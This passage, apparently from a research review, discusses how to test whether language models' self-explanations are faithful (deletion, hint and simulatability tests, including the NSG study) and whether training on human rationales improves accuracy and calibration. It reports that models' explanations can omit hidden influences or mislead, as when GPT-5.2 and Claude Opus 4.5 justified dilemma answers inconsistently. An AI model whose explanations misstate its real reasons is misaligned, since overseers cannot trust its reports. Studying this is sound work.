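Brandl and Eberle reached the opposite conclusion with mostly newer models that had no extra training. Masking words a model had named reduced its confidence faster than masking words chosen by gradient-based methods. Many of the gradient-based words were formatting marks or the names of news agencies. But the comparison favours the models' own highlights, because Brandl and Eberle masked the named words in whatever order lowered confidence fastest and kept the gradient-based words in their original order. Masking the named words in random order had a weaker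 effect. The two studies also differ in their models, tasks and scores, so they don't settle which kind of highlight is more faithful.

A gentler alternative to deleting words is to remove random parts of the model's numerical representation of each word. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) chose this approach for *EvalxNLP*, a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, because earlier research had found complete deletion to be an inaccurate test of faithfulness. They compared eight methods on film reviews. In the text they call DeepLIFT the most faithful overall, but in their table a simpler gradient method, Saliency, has the best scores for both soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness. Saliency also comes last on another faithfulness score, which tracks the model's performance as the most important words are removed, so its rank among the eight depends heavily on which score is used.

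### Inserted words and hints

Researchers test whether a written explanation is faithful by adding something to the input and checking whether the explanation mentions it. They can't test the explanation by deleting it, because it isn't part of the input. In a test that Sun describes, Atanasova and colleagues insert a word. If the prediction changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

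Suppose the premise is "A man plays guitar on stage" and the hypothesis is "A man plays music". Inserting "secretly" before "plays music" changes a model's label from "entailment" to "neutral". The explanation "Playing on stage is not secret" would pass the test. "A guitar is not always used for music" would fail because it doesn't mention secrecy, which was evidently connected with the change of label. Later versions of the test count shifts in probability as well as changed labels, or alter a concept instead of adding a word.

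Hint tests apply the same idea to a model's reasoning. The researcher adds a hint unrelated to the subject, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, or a series of examples where the first option is always right. If the hint changes the answer, the reasoning should mention the hint.

Both tests are better at finding omissions than at showing that an explanation is faithful. For example, an explanation that listed every word of the input would never fail the inserted-word test. According to Sun, critics argue that such tests measure only whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, not whether the same internal computation produced both. A model may also leave out a hint because it had too little room to write down all its reasoning.

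These tests also detect less as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A hint test only works when the hint changes the model's answer, and this happens less often with newer models. If the answer stays the same, there is no hidden influence that the explanation should have mentioned. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of whether reasoning was faithful.

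### Simulatability and label leakage

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps an observer, either a person or another model, predict the model's output. The observer guesses the output with and without the explanation, and the difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain.

Label leakage can inflate this gain. An observer who reads PubMedQA's conclusion that statin therapy "seems to reduce" atrial fibrillation can tell that the model answered "yes" without learning anything about why. In 2020, Peter Hase and three colleagues proposed a correction, leakage-adjusted simulatability. They first check whether the observer can guess the output from the explanation alone. If so, the explanation counts as leaking. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and take the plain average of the two:

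adjusted gain = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 out of 100 explanations leak the label. Without explanations, the observer guesses 60% of the outputs correctly in both the leaking and the non-leaking group. With explanations, accuracy rises to 95% in the leaking group and falls to 55% in the other. The uncorrected gain is 27 percentage points, which comes from the explanations that gave the answer away. The adjusted gain is the average of the two groups' changes, 35 and −5 points, which is 15 points.

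The correction limits the influence of leakage but does not remove it, because the leaking explanations still supply half of the score. It also gives a lot of weight to the 20 explanations that don't leak. An explanation can also count as leaking simply because it gives a good reason, as the percentages in the statin trial do.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

In a study posted in February 2026, Mayne and colleagues avoid most of this problem by having the observer predict the answer to a different question. A model answers a question and explains its answer. Another model, the predictor, sees that question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer a second, similar question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. An explanation can't help the predictor just by giving away the first answer, because the predictor already has it.

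Suppose a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A predictor then uses the explanation to predict the model's answer for a second patient, who differs from the first only in age. If age determined the first answer, a faithful explanation should mention it, and the predictor can work out whether the answer will change.

The score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), divides the gain by the largest gain that was possible. If A is the predictor's accuracy:

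NSG = (A with explanation − A without explanation) / (1 − A without explanation)

For Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, explanations raised prediction accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%. This gain of 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6 gives an NSG of 36.5%. An NSG of 100% would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative NSG means that they made predictions worse.

The choice of the second question matters a great deal. If it differs too much from the first, the predictor needs to know other things about the model. Mayne and colleagues take an example from earlier research, in which a model answers that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea. Its explanation is that a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one gram. This doesn't reveal how the model would answer if asked whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. A program that makes questions by altering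 words can also produce nonsense, such as a medically impossible description of a cancer patient.

The researchers therefore wrote short descriptions from real records in seven existing datasets. Six of the datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, the recurrence of breast cancer, employees leaving a company, income and bank marketing. In these six, the two records in each pair differ in at most two features. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Mayne and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Five models, which may overlap with those 18, served as predictors.

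Explanations helped for all 18 models, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. Results for some of them, averaged over the predictors, were:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
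| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models gave the least informative explanations, but informativeness showed no clear trend beyond a modest model size. More reasoning before the answer made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for the user were more helpful than the raw reasoning, perhaps because the explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning averaged 722.

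Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, which happened in about 5–15% of cases. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would have predicted that it would also continue with the men and women swapped, but it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

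"Highly misleading" is a strong term here, because the definition in the paper's appendix requires only that the predictors be wrong with the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it. Some of these explanations may have failed to help rather than caused the mistake. The models were also somewhat inconsistent, and an accurate explanation of one answer can't help a predictor foresee an arbitrary change in the model's answers.

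NSG also varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for Moral Machines, where several models' explanations made predictions worse and Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. On questions about income, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they weighed relevant facts and were not concealing prejudice, but the dilemma about men and women is an exception.

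### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge?

A plausible explanation might help a predictor whether or not it describes the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another company that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were consistently more helpful, but not by much:

| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
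|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Between 88% and 95% of the gain could therefore be obtained with explanations from a model that had no access to the inner workings of the one it was explaining. Those explanations may still be true of the explained model, since models trained on similar data may judge heart disease by similar criteria. But a high NSG is mostly evidence of a sensible account of the task, and only to a small extent evidence of self-knowledge.

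Part of the gain also comes from reducing the predictors' tendency to predict changes that don't occur. Without an explanation, they wrongly predicted that the answer would change in 17–39% of the cases where it stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to 12–20%. The two strongest predictors made this error least and benefited least from explanations, gaining about 5 percentage points compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Applying the NSG formula to their average accuracy gives roughly 24%, compared with about a third for the weaker predictors. The score therefore depends on the predictor, and a still better one might benefit either less or more from the explanations.

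### Do faithfulness tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in a July 2026 position paper that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations. They mainly criticize tests that alter the input and compare the outputs. According to an analysis by Jacovi and Goldberg, such tests rely on three assumptions, and Herrewijnen and colleagues think language models violate all of them.

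Three assumptions about model reasoning can fail for language models. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, but even a single language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, with different explanations. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, but removing a comma can change a language model's answer. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. When the input is altered, a language model may ignore it and answer from what it learned in training, or refuse to answer because the text is unusual.

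These are good reasons not to treat a single deletion score as a measurement of faithfulness, and Fayyaz and colleagues' fully masked inputs illustrate the last one well. The argument that deletion tests are useless is weaker. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if a prediction stays the same after the words identified as important in an explanation are deleted, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. They report no experiments. They also set simulatability aside in a footnote as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, and mention Mayne and colleagues' study only in a list of references, so they don't address the strongest recent evidence against their position.

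Several of the objections apply to that study, though with less force. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of inconsistency for two models by asking the same questions repeatedly. A predictor that always named Qwen 3 32B's most common answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%. With three differently worded prompts, that model scored between 26% and 30% on three of the datasets, and the differences were within the margin of error. However, the researchers varied only the role they assigned to the model, not details such as commas. The main test deletes nothing and uses records of real cases.

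Researchers disagree more sharply about whether a model can know why it gave an answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that it can't, because it writes the explanation by the same process as any other text and has no access to information about how it made the prediction. Mayne and colleagues see the advantage of a model's own explanations as evidence that it has such access. They point especially to the Gemma models, whose own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 percentage points even though the models hadn't written out any reasoning beforehand that they could have consulted. This advantage would be hard to explain if the explanations had nothing to do with the model that wrote them, but it doesn't require introspection. A model that gives weight to a patient's age when deciding may also tend to mention age when explaining, because the same associations shape both texts.

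Mayne and colleagues' results show that, on average, self-explanations contain information about how a model will treat similar cases, at least when it classifies short descriptions and has no obvious reason to mislead. They do not show that any particular explanation is faithful, or that it describes the computation behind the answer. An explanation can predict behaviour by naming a feature that only correlates with the real cause.

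Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. They add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs a way to test faithfulness.

No one has yet applied Mayne and colleagues' test to scientific papers, which don't come as tables of features to compare. They did try it on written questions about social stereotypes, using a language model to produce the variations, and Qwen 3 32B scored only 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B only 2.9%. Evidence Inference might provide more natural variations, such as the two doses in the liraglutide trial. If a model explained its answer about the higher dose faithfully, an observer should be able to predict its answer about the lower one.

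## Does training on explanations make classifiers more accurate?

An annotator who labels a film review "positive" has noticed which phrases were enthusiastic, but a classifier trained only on the label has to discover them by comparing many reviews. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, proposed that annotators also highlight the evidence for each label, so that a classifier could learn from fewer labelled texts. They tried this on film reviews with a linear model, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights in a text, and they used the highlights to constrain those weights.

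Researchers have since tried many ways of using explanations to train language models, which Hase and Bansal sort into the three roles of target, input and prior. In their account, training looks for the model parameters θ that are most probable given the texts X and the labels Y:

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) p(θ)

An explanation used as a target is added to Y, the outputs the model learns to predict, and one used as an input is added to X, the data it predicts from. An explanation used as a prior shapes p(θ), which favours some versions of the model over others regardless of the labels. Zaidan and colleagues' highlights served as a prior.

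### Explanations as outputs

A model can learn to write the explanation along with the label. Training then minimises

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the text and yₜ is the t-th word of the output. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to every word of the correct output, whether it belongs to the label or to the explanation. Hase and Bansal list four studies from 2018 to 2020 that used explanations in this way, including Camburu and colleagues' work on e-SNLI and Narang and colleagues' experiments. None of them found that the labels became more accurate. Hase and Bansal call it surprising, and possibly concerning, that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on how well it labels. PubMedQA's extra task of predicting the conclusion's words, with its tiny gains, fits the same pattern.

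Clinical trials provide a striking exception. Wadhwa, DeYoung and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Extracting Interventions, Outcomes, and Findings from RCT Reports with LLMs*, trained versions of Flan-T5, a language model from Google, on 1,964 abstracts from Evidence Inference. The model received only the abstract, without a prompt, and had to list every result in it. For a trial of zinc against warts, one item in the list should contain:

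- **Treatment:** zinc sulfate capsules
- **Comparator:** placebo
- **Outcome:** warts
- **Evidence:** the sentence reporting that the warts disappeared in 68.4% of the treated patients and 63.9% of the placebo group (p = 0.68)
- **Label:** no significant difference

Wadhwa and colleagues also trained a version that left out the evidence:

| Model | Writes the evidence? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
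|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 base | yes | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Flan-T5 large | yes | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Flan-T5 large | no | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Adding evidence helped more than increasing the model's size, as the smaller model with evidence easily beat the larger one without it. Evidence probably helps because the model writes it before the label, so it can use the two percentages and the p-value when it generates "no significant difference". In Narang and colleagues' format, the label came first, so the explanation could not affect it.

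However, these scores count a result as correct only if the treatment, comparator and outcome are right as well as the label. Flan-T5 large scored 0.79 at finding those three elements, but Wadhwa and colleagues give no such figure for the version without evidence. The evidence may therefore have helped the model find the comparisons, label them, or both. The test set is also small, with 89 abstracts.

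Some of the apparent labelling errors were harmless. In 12.3% of the model's results, the comparison was right but the label was wrong because the model had swapped the treatment with the comparator or reworded the outcome. For example, it reported that the diabetes drug canagliflozin increased "body weight reduction", while the reference answer was that the drug decreased body weight.

### Explanations as constraints on attention

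Most recent attempts to use highlights adjust the model's attention weights. The loss has two parts:

L = L_label + α L_attention

L_attention is small when the model's attention falls on the words annotators highlighted and not on others, and α sets its weight. For the race-dog pair, a model that attended mainly to "white" and "runs" would incur a penalty even if it chose the right label. Once trained, the classifier can label new texts without highlights.

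A language model has many sets of attention weights, and researchers must choose which to adjust. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) makes this choice by testing different parts of the model. It applies the attention penalty only to posts labelled hateful or offensive, because normal posts have no highlights. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) re-implements the method and compares reading the weights from a single marker at the start of the text with averaging them over all positions.

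In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) ran the broadest test so far, training four small language models on 14 versions of six datasets, including e-SNLI, HateXplain and a collection of arguments on controversial topics. They gave both parts of the loss equal weight, adjusted the attention in each model's last layer, and ran each setup three times. The table counts the versions on which the F1 score for the labels changed. A change is consistent if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, although an interval based on three runs is only a rough guide.

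| Model | Better on average | Consistently better | Consistently worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 | 2 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 | 1 |

Training with highlights consistently improved scores in 10 of 56 cases and consistently lowered them in 6. None of the four models improved on e-SNLI. The largest gain was ModernBERT's on HateXplain, where its score rose by 22%, from 0.50 to about 0.61. But BERT scored 0.66 on the same task without highlights, so the gain mostly made up for ModernBERT's low baseline. BERT improved most on arguments about topics absent from its training data, from 0.69 to 0.79. The other three models did slightly worse on that task when trained with highlights.

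Earlier results were just as mixed. According to Kamp and colleagues' review, Stacey and colleagues improved natural language inference by supervising attention, but Kozlova and colleagues found mostly no improvement when they used records of people's eye movements as highlights for a different task.

### Hiding the rest of the text

A stricter constraint is to prevent the classifier from reading anything except the highlight. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, used a system with two parts, an extractor that marks words and a predictor that chooses the label from the marked words. If αᵢ is 1 when an annotator highlighted word i and 0 otherwise, and α̂ᵢ is the extractor's own decision, the loss is

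L = L_label + (λ/n) Σᵢ L_word(αᵢ, α̂ᵢ)

where n is the number of words, L_word measures the error on each one, and λ sets the weight of the highlights.

They tested the system on FEVER, e-SNLI and MultiRC, a dataset of short passages with questions and possible answers that are true or false. The accuracy was:

| System | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, reading the full text | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
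| Extractor trained without human highlights | 67.2% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Extractor trained with human highlights | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Best variant | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

Ordinary training on human highlights made the system slightly worse than plain BERT on two of the three datasets. The reported 3% gain on MultiRC came from the best of 72 variants. In this variant, training penalized missing a highlighted word five times as heavily as marking an extra one, and the extractor selected whole sentences. The system also tagged each word as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unmarked text.

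Luck probably doesn't explain the full gain, although picking the best of 72 variants favours lucky ones. When Carton and colleagues compared all the variants, each of the three changes raised accuracy on MultiRC by one to two percentage points. A disadvantage of the tags is that the predictor can read the full text again, so it no longer has to base its answer on the marked words. The gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant.

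### Why a good highlight may not help a model

One MultiRC passage says that Susan has five friends and calls them all to invite them to her birthday party. The question is how many people she called, and the suggested answer is five. A system trained without human highlights failed to mark the statement that she has five friends and rejected the answer. When given only the human highlight, it accepted the answer. Across MultiRC, a BERT model trained on full passages was 74% accurate when it read only the human highlights and 68% accurate when it read the full passages. On e-SNLI, reading only the highlights reduced BERT's accuracy from 90% to 74%.

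Even where human highlights help, a classifier has to find the right words in a new text itself. Carton and colleagues removed random words from the MultiRC highlights, and the advantage over the full passage disappeared once about 40% of the highlighted words were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. This explains much of the table above. The ordinary extractor found 53% of the highlighted words, less than the roughly 60% needed, while the best variant found 78%. On FEVER and e-SNLI, the extractor would have needed to find more than 90%, which no version in the table did.

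Results on HateXplain hint at something similar. Kamp and colleagues compared highlights of every word that at least one annotator had marked with shorter highlights of only the words that all annotators had marked. The longer highlights helped each of the four models at least as much as the shorter ones.

Some human highlights are enough for a person but mislead the model. About 26% of the human highlights in MultiRC led BERT to the wrong answer, and in roughly a quarter of those cases it would have been right with the full passage. One claim in FEVER is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The human highlight leaves out the sentence naming Legendary's actual owner, the Chinese conglomerate Wanda Group. Carton and colleagues' best system marked this sentence but still classified the claim as supported by the text. It seems to have lacked an assumption that people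 make without noticing, that a subsidiary of one conglomerate isn't normally a subsidiary of its rival.

Carton and colleagues tried ignoring misleading highlights during training, but accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.6% on FEVER and from 90.1% to 88.8% on e-SNLI. They suspect that too few highlights remained to learn from.

Kamp and colleagues tested whether sufficiency scores could predict which datasets have useful highlights. BERT tended to gain more from highlights that were closer to sufficient, but the correlation (−0.49) is based on only six datasets and could easily be due to chance. The other models showed little or no such relationship.

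Their results for individual texts suggest the opposite, since the classifiers were right more often when the words outside the highlight mattered a lot. This is weaker evidence about highlights than it seems, because it follows partly from how sufficiency is calculated. A sufficiency score above 0.5 is possible only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 when it reads the full text, so its prediction must be right.

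A highlight can also be redundant because the model already relies on the same words. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) compares adding highlights to a set of medical reports with adding more labelled reports. The extra reports drew the models to the highlighted words about as well as the highlights did by one of its two measures of attention, but less well by the other.

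Finally, a highlight can steer a model away from a shortcut. Kamp and colleagues point out that this may lower the model's test score, because the test data usually contains the same shortcut as the training data. Accuracy on such a test is a poor measure of what the model learned from the highlights.

### Attention and evidence in trial reports

Vargas, Valem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Topical Similarity*, applied attention supervision to Evidence Inference. Their model doesn't choose a label. It receives a prompt about a treatment, a comparator and an outcome, and ranks the passages of an article so that the one containing the doctors' evidence comes first. Its loss is

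L = L_ranking + λ KL(r ‖ a)

where a is the model's attention to each word in the correct passage, and r is the same kind of distribution based on the doctors' snippet. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two match. Vargas and colleagues give nouns and verbs in the snippet the most weight, numbers somewhat less and words such as "the" very little.

| Weight of the doctors' highlights (λ) | Prompts with evidence in the top passage | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
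|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.9% | 0.207 |
| 0.01 | 24.7% | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 22.9% | 0.094 |

Giving the highlights more weight made the model worse at its task, although its sufficiency score improved. Vargas and colleagues describe the losses as minor. That is fair for the smaller weight, especially as they used a single random seed, but with the larger weight the model succeeded nearly 12% less often. The doctors' snippets were still essential because they determined which passages counted as correct, but marking the words within those passages did not make the ranking more accurate.

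In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) use highlights to make a classifier's explanations more plausible, and they expect its accuracy to decline as the highlights are given more weight. They produce a range of models that balance accuracy and plausibility differently, and let the user choose among them. They report that explanations can become considerably more plausible with little loss of accuracy.

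### Retrieved explanations as inputs

A classifier can also read explanations when it makes a prediction. Hase and Bansal's system never receives the explanation of the item it is labelling, which might give away the answer. Instead it searches the training data for explanations of other items:

p(y | x) = Σₑ p(y | x, e) p(e | x)

For each retrieved explanation e, the system estimates the probability of label y given the text x and that explanation. It then averages these estimates, giving more weight to explanations it scores as more relevant to x. Training the search and the classifier together means the system can learn which explanations improve its predictions.

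To find out when training on explanations helps, Hase and Bansal invented a task of labeling sequences of 20 numbers. One sequence begins 962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40, and its explanation is 962, 80, 40, 17, 27. The 962 links the sequence to the explanation. The 1 means that the label depends on the explanation's first pair, 80 and 40, and specifically on whether the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. If the second number were 2, the label would depend on the 17s and 27s.

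With 5,000 training sequences, models without explanations stayed below 65% accuracy, while the system that retrieved explanations exceeded 95%, and its best version exceeded 98%. Training without explanations on ten times as many sequences gave only 87%, so explanations can improve accuracy far more than extra labels do.

The success was fragile, though. Without the linking number at the start of each sequence, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. In another test, the explanation added to the end of each sequence contained only the two numbers to be counted, which a person would find more helpful than four. Accuracy was around 75%, a level the model could reach without knowing which pair mattered. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as its author does.

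The method made almost no difference to accuracy on real data. Hase and Bansal tested it on e-SNLI and on SemEval and TACRED, two datasets whose labels give the relationship between two people or things mentioned in a sentence. In nine comparisons with different amounts of training data, retrieval changed accuracy by between −0.35 and +0.63 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Increasing the number of labelled TACRED sentences from 5,000 to 10,000 significantly raised accuracy, by 1.28 points.

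The null result is most convincing for e-SNLI, which has 549,367 training explanations. SemEval had only 203 and TACRED 169, so the system had little to retrieve. But the e-SNLI explanations are too specific to help with examples on other subjects. For a premise about a baby with a guitar and the hypothesis "A blonde baby", the explanation is "Not all babies are blonde", which doesn't help classify examples about dogs or racetracks. In the invented task, ten training sequences shared each explanation.

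Hase and Bansal list six conditions for success. Among other things, an explanation has to be relevant to examples other than the one it was written for, and it has to add something that the model can't easily infer from the text. An explanation that not all babies are blonde, for instance, presumably adds nothing to what a language model already knows. Hase and Bansal expected explanations to become less necessary as models gained such knowledge, but they also expected better models to make better use of explanations.

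### Explanations supplied with the test item

Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, report much larger gains from a simpler method. They took 840 pairs from e-SNLI and the 750 health claims in HealthFC, and gave each item its own explanation, written either by people or by one of four language models. They trained four small models, including BERT, on items with explanations, and included explanations with the test items too. They also gave explanations to three larger models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, without training them on the task.

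The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no explanations. Dhaini and colleagues don't state the figures for human explanations directly, but those figures can be calculated from the differences in their tables.

| Classifiers | Source of explanations | e-SNLI | HealthFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained | people | +29 | +3 |
| Small, trained | language models | +8 to +19 | +4 to +7 |
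| Larger, untrained | people | +15 | −9 |
| Larger, untrained | language models | −16 to −7 | −8 to +5 |

The 29-point gain looks like leakage, since Camburu and colleagues' classifier predicted almost 97% of e-SNLI's labels from the human explanations alone. A small model can predict the label from stock phrases in the explanations without using the two sentences it is supposed to compare.

Average accuracy without explanations was also low. It was at most 71%, since a gain of 29 points could not take it above 100%. This was probably because each model trained on just 672 pairs. Hase and Bansal's classifier reached 84.8% with 5,000 labelled pairs and no explanations.

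Dhaini and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by instructing the language models not to reveal or hint at the label. This may be one reason the models' explanations helped less on e-SNLI than the human ones. But a good reason often suggests the label anyway, as "Not all babies are blonde" does.

They also tried attaching randomly chosen explanations, which worked less well than the real ones. They conclude, correctly, that the content of an explanation matters, but leakage would produce the same result, since a random explanation often points to the wrong label. It would be more informative to train a classifier on the explanations alone, as Camburu and colleagues did, or to train it with explanations and test it without them, but the main text reports neither test.

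On HealthFC, the small models gained little from human explanations, even though these summarise the medical evidence and often nearly state the verdict. The models already received that evidence with each claim, so a summary had less to add.

Dhaini and colleagues suggest that the larger models lost accuracy because the explanations clashed with the models' own reasoning, but the format may also have contributed. Each explanation was added to the end of the hypothesis or claim, which changed the statement the model had to judge. When that statement becomes "A blonde baby. Not all babies are blonde.", a model has no way of learning, without training, to treat the second sentence as a comment on the first.

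All these gains require an explanation for every new item, and a person who can write one has already decided on the label.

A language model can write the explanations more cheaply, and those by GPT-4o mini raised the small models' accuracy on e-SNLI by up to 19 points. Dhaini and colleagues don't say in their main text whether they gave GPT-4o mini the correct labels before it wrote the explanations. If they did, the result wouldn't carry over to new items, whose labels nobody knows yet. If they didn't, GPT-4o mini did much of the classifying, and the small models' accuracy should be compared with GPT-4o mini's own.

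## Does training on explanations make models more reliable?

A classifier can do well on a test and still be unreliable. It may be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, or it may have scored well by using a shortcut that fails on new texts. Researchers detect misplaced confidence by measuring calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They detect shortcuts by testing the model on texts where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, or on data from another source.

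### Expected calibration error

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. The usual measure of how far a model departs from this is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

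ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

N is the number of predictions and |Bₘ| the number in bin m. Here are invented figures for a model that has checked 20 claims:

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.14. Nearly all of it comes from the claims the model was most confident about, which readers are least likely to check.

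A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. A program that answered "yes" to all 1,000 labelled questions in PubMedQA, each time with a confidence of 0.552, would have an ECE of zero, because 55.2% of the answers are "yes". But its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers, so it wouldn't help anyone tell them apart.

### Eighteen tasks, with and without explanations

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, measured how training on explanations affects accuracy and calibration. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, on 18 tasks with 20,000 examples each. GPT-3.5 wrote an explanation for every example, and the researchers kept only those that ended in the correct answer. They trained one version of the model to write the explanation and then the answer, and another to give only the answer. At test time, each version answered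 every question ten times with some randomness. The researchers used the most common answer as the prediction and its share of the ten answers as the confidence.

Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four sets of mathematics problems and also rose on two sets of school science questions. It fell on 11 of the other 12 tasks. Those 12 include sentiment, topic, paraphrase and natural language inference, which are common text classification tasks.

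To find out why, Zhu and colleagues examined 100 questions that only the version trained without explanations had answered correctly. The model trained with explanations gave an illogical explanation in 57% of cases, missed the point in 18%, and only restated the question in 23%. In one example, a news item reported that the computer company Sun Microsystems had postponed a user conference. The model wrote about the company's decisions and chose "business", as many people would, but the correct label was "science and technology". In a further experiment on three tasks, the researchers replaced the explanations with meaningless markers of similar length, and accuracy returned to roughly the level of training on labels alone. The harm therefore came from the content of the explanations, not their length or format.

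Calibration was better with explanations than without them on 12 of the 18 tasks. These are the ECE figures for the five tasks that improved most:

| Task | Untrained, no explanation | Untrained, with explanation | Trained on labels only | Trained with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.180 | 0.082 | 0.581 | 0.037 |
| MultiArith (mathematics) | 0.215 | 0.251 | 0.612 | 0.057 |
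| ASDiv (mathematics) | 0.077 | 0.054 | 0.501 | 0.063 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 0.082 | 0.039 | 0.525 | 0.041 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.057 | 0.100 | 0.313 | 0.096 |
| Average | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.506 | 0.059 |

Training on labels alone badly damaged calibration, but training with explanations did not. Zhu and colleagues suggest that once a model gets its training examples right, it can reduce its loss further only by becoming more confident, so it becomes overconfident. When the target is a whole paragraph, the answer accounts for only a small part of the loss, so there is less pressure to push its probability towards 100%. They did not test this hypothesis.

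### Accuracy and calibration change together

Across the 18 tasks, the two changes lie close to a straight line:

ΔECE = 0.7479 ΔAcc + 0.0456

ΔAcc is the change in accuracy from adding explanations, and ΔECE is the reduction in calibration error, so positive values of both are improvements. The line crosses zero ΔECE where accuracy falls by about six points. A model can therefore lose a little accuracy on a task and still be better calibrated, which happened on at least five of the 18 tasks.

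The correlation is 0.97, but much of it may come from how ECE is calculated. If a model is always 95% confident, its ECE is 0.95 minus its accuracy, so each point of accuracy it gains lowers its ECE by a point, even if explanations leave its confidence unchanged. The mathematics tasks also lie far from most of the others, and a few distant points can produce a high correlation almost by themselves. Zhu and colleagues found correlations of about 0.99 for three other models on six tasks each, but ECE depends on accuracy in the same way there.

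They attribute both changes to the difficulty of the task, which they measured in three ways. The length of GPT-3.5's explanations had no relation to the gain in accuracy. The length of those by the untrained LLaMA-2 did, with a correlation of 0.71. The accuracy of the model trained on labels alone was the best predictor, at 0.93:

ΔAcc = −0.8031 Acc(labels only) + 0.6730

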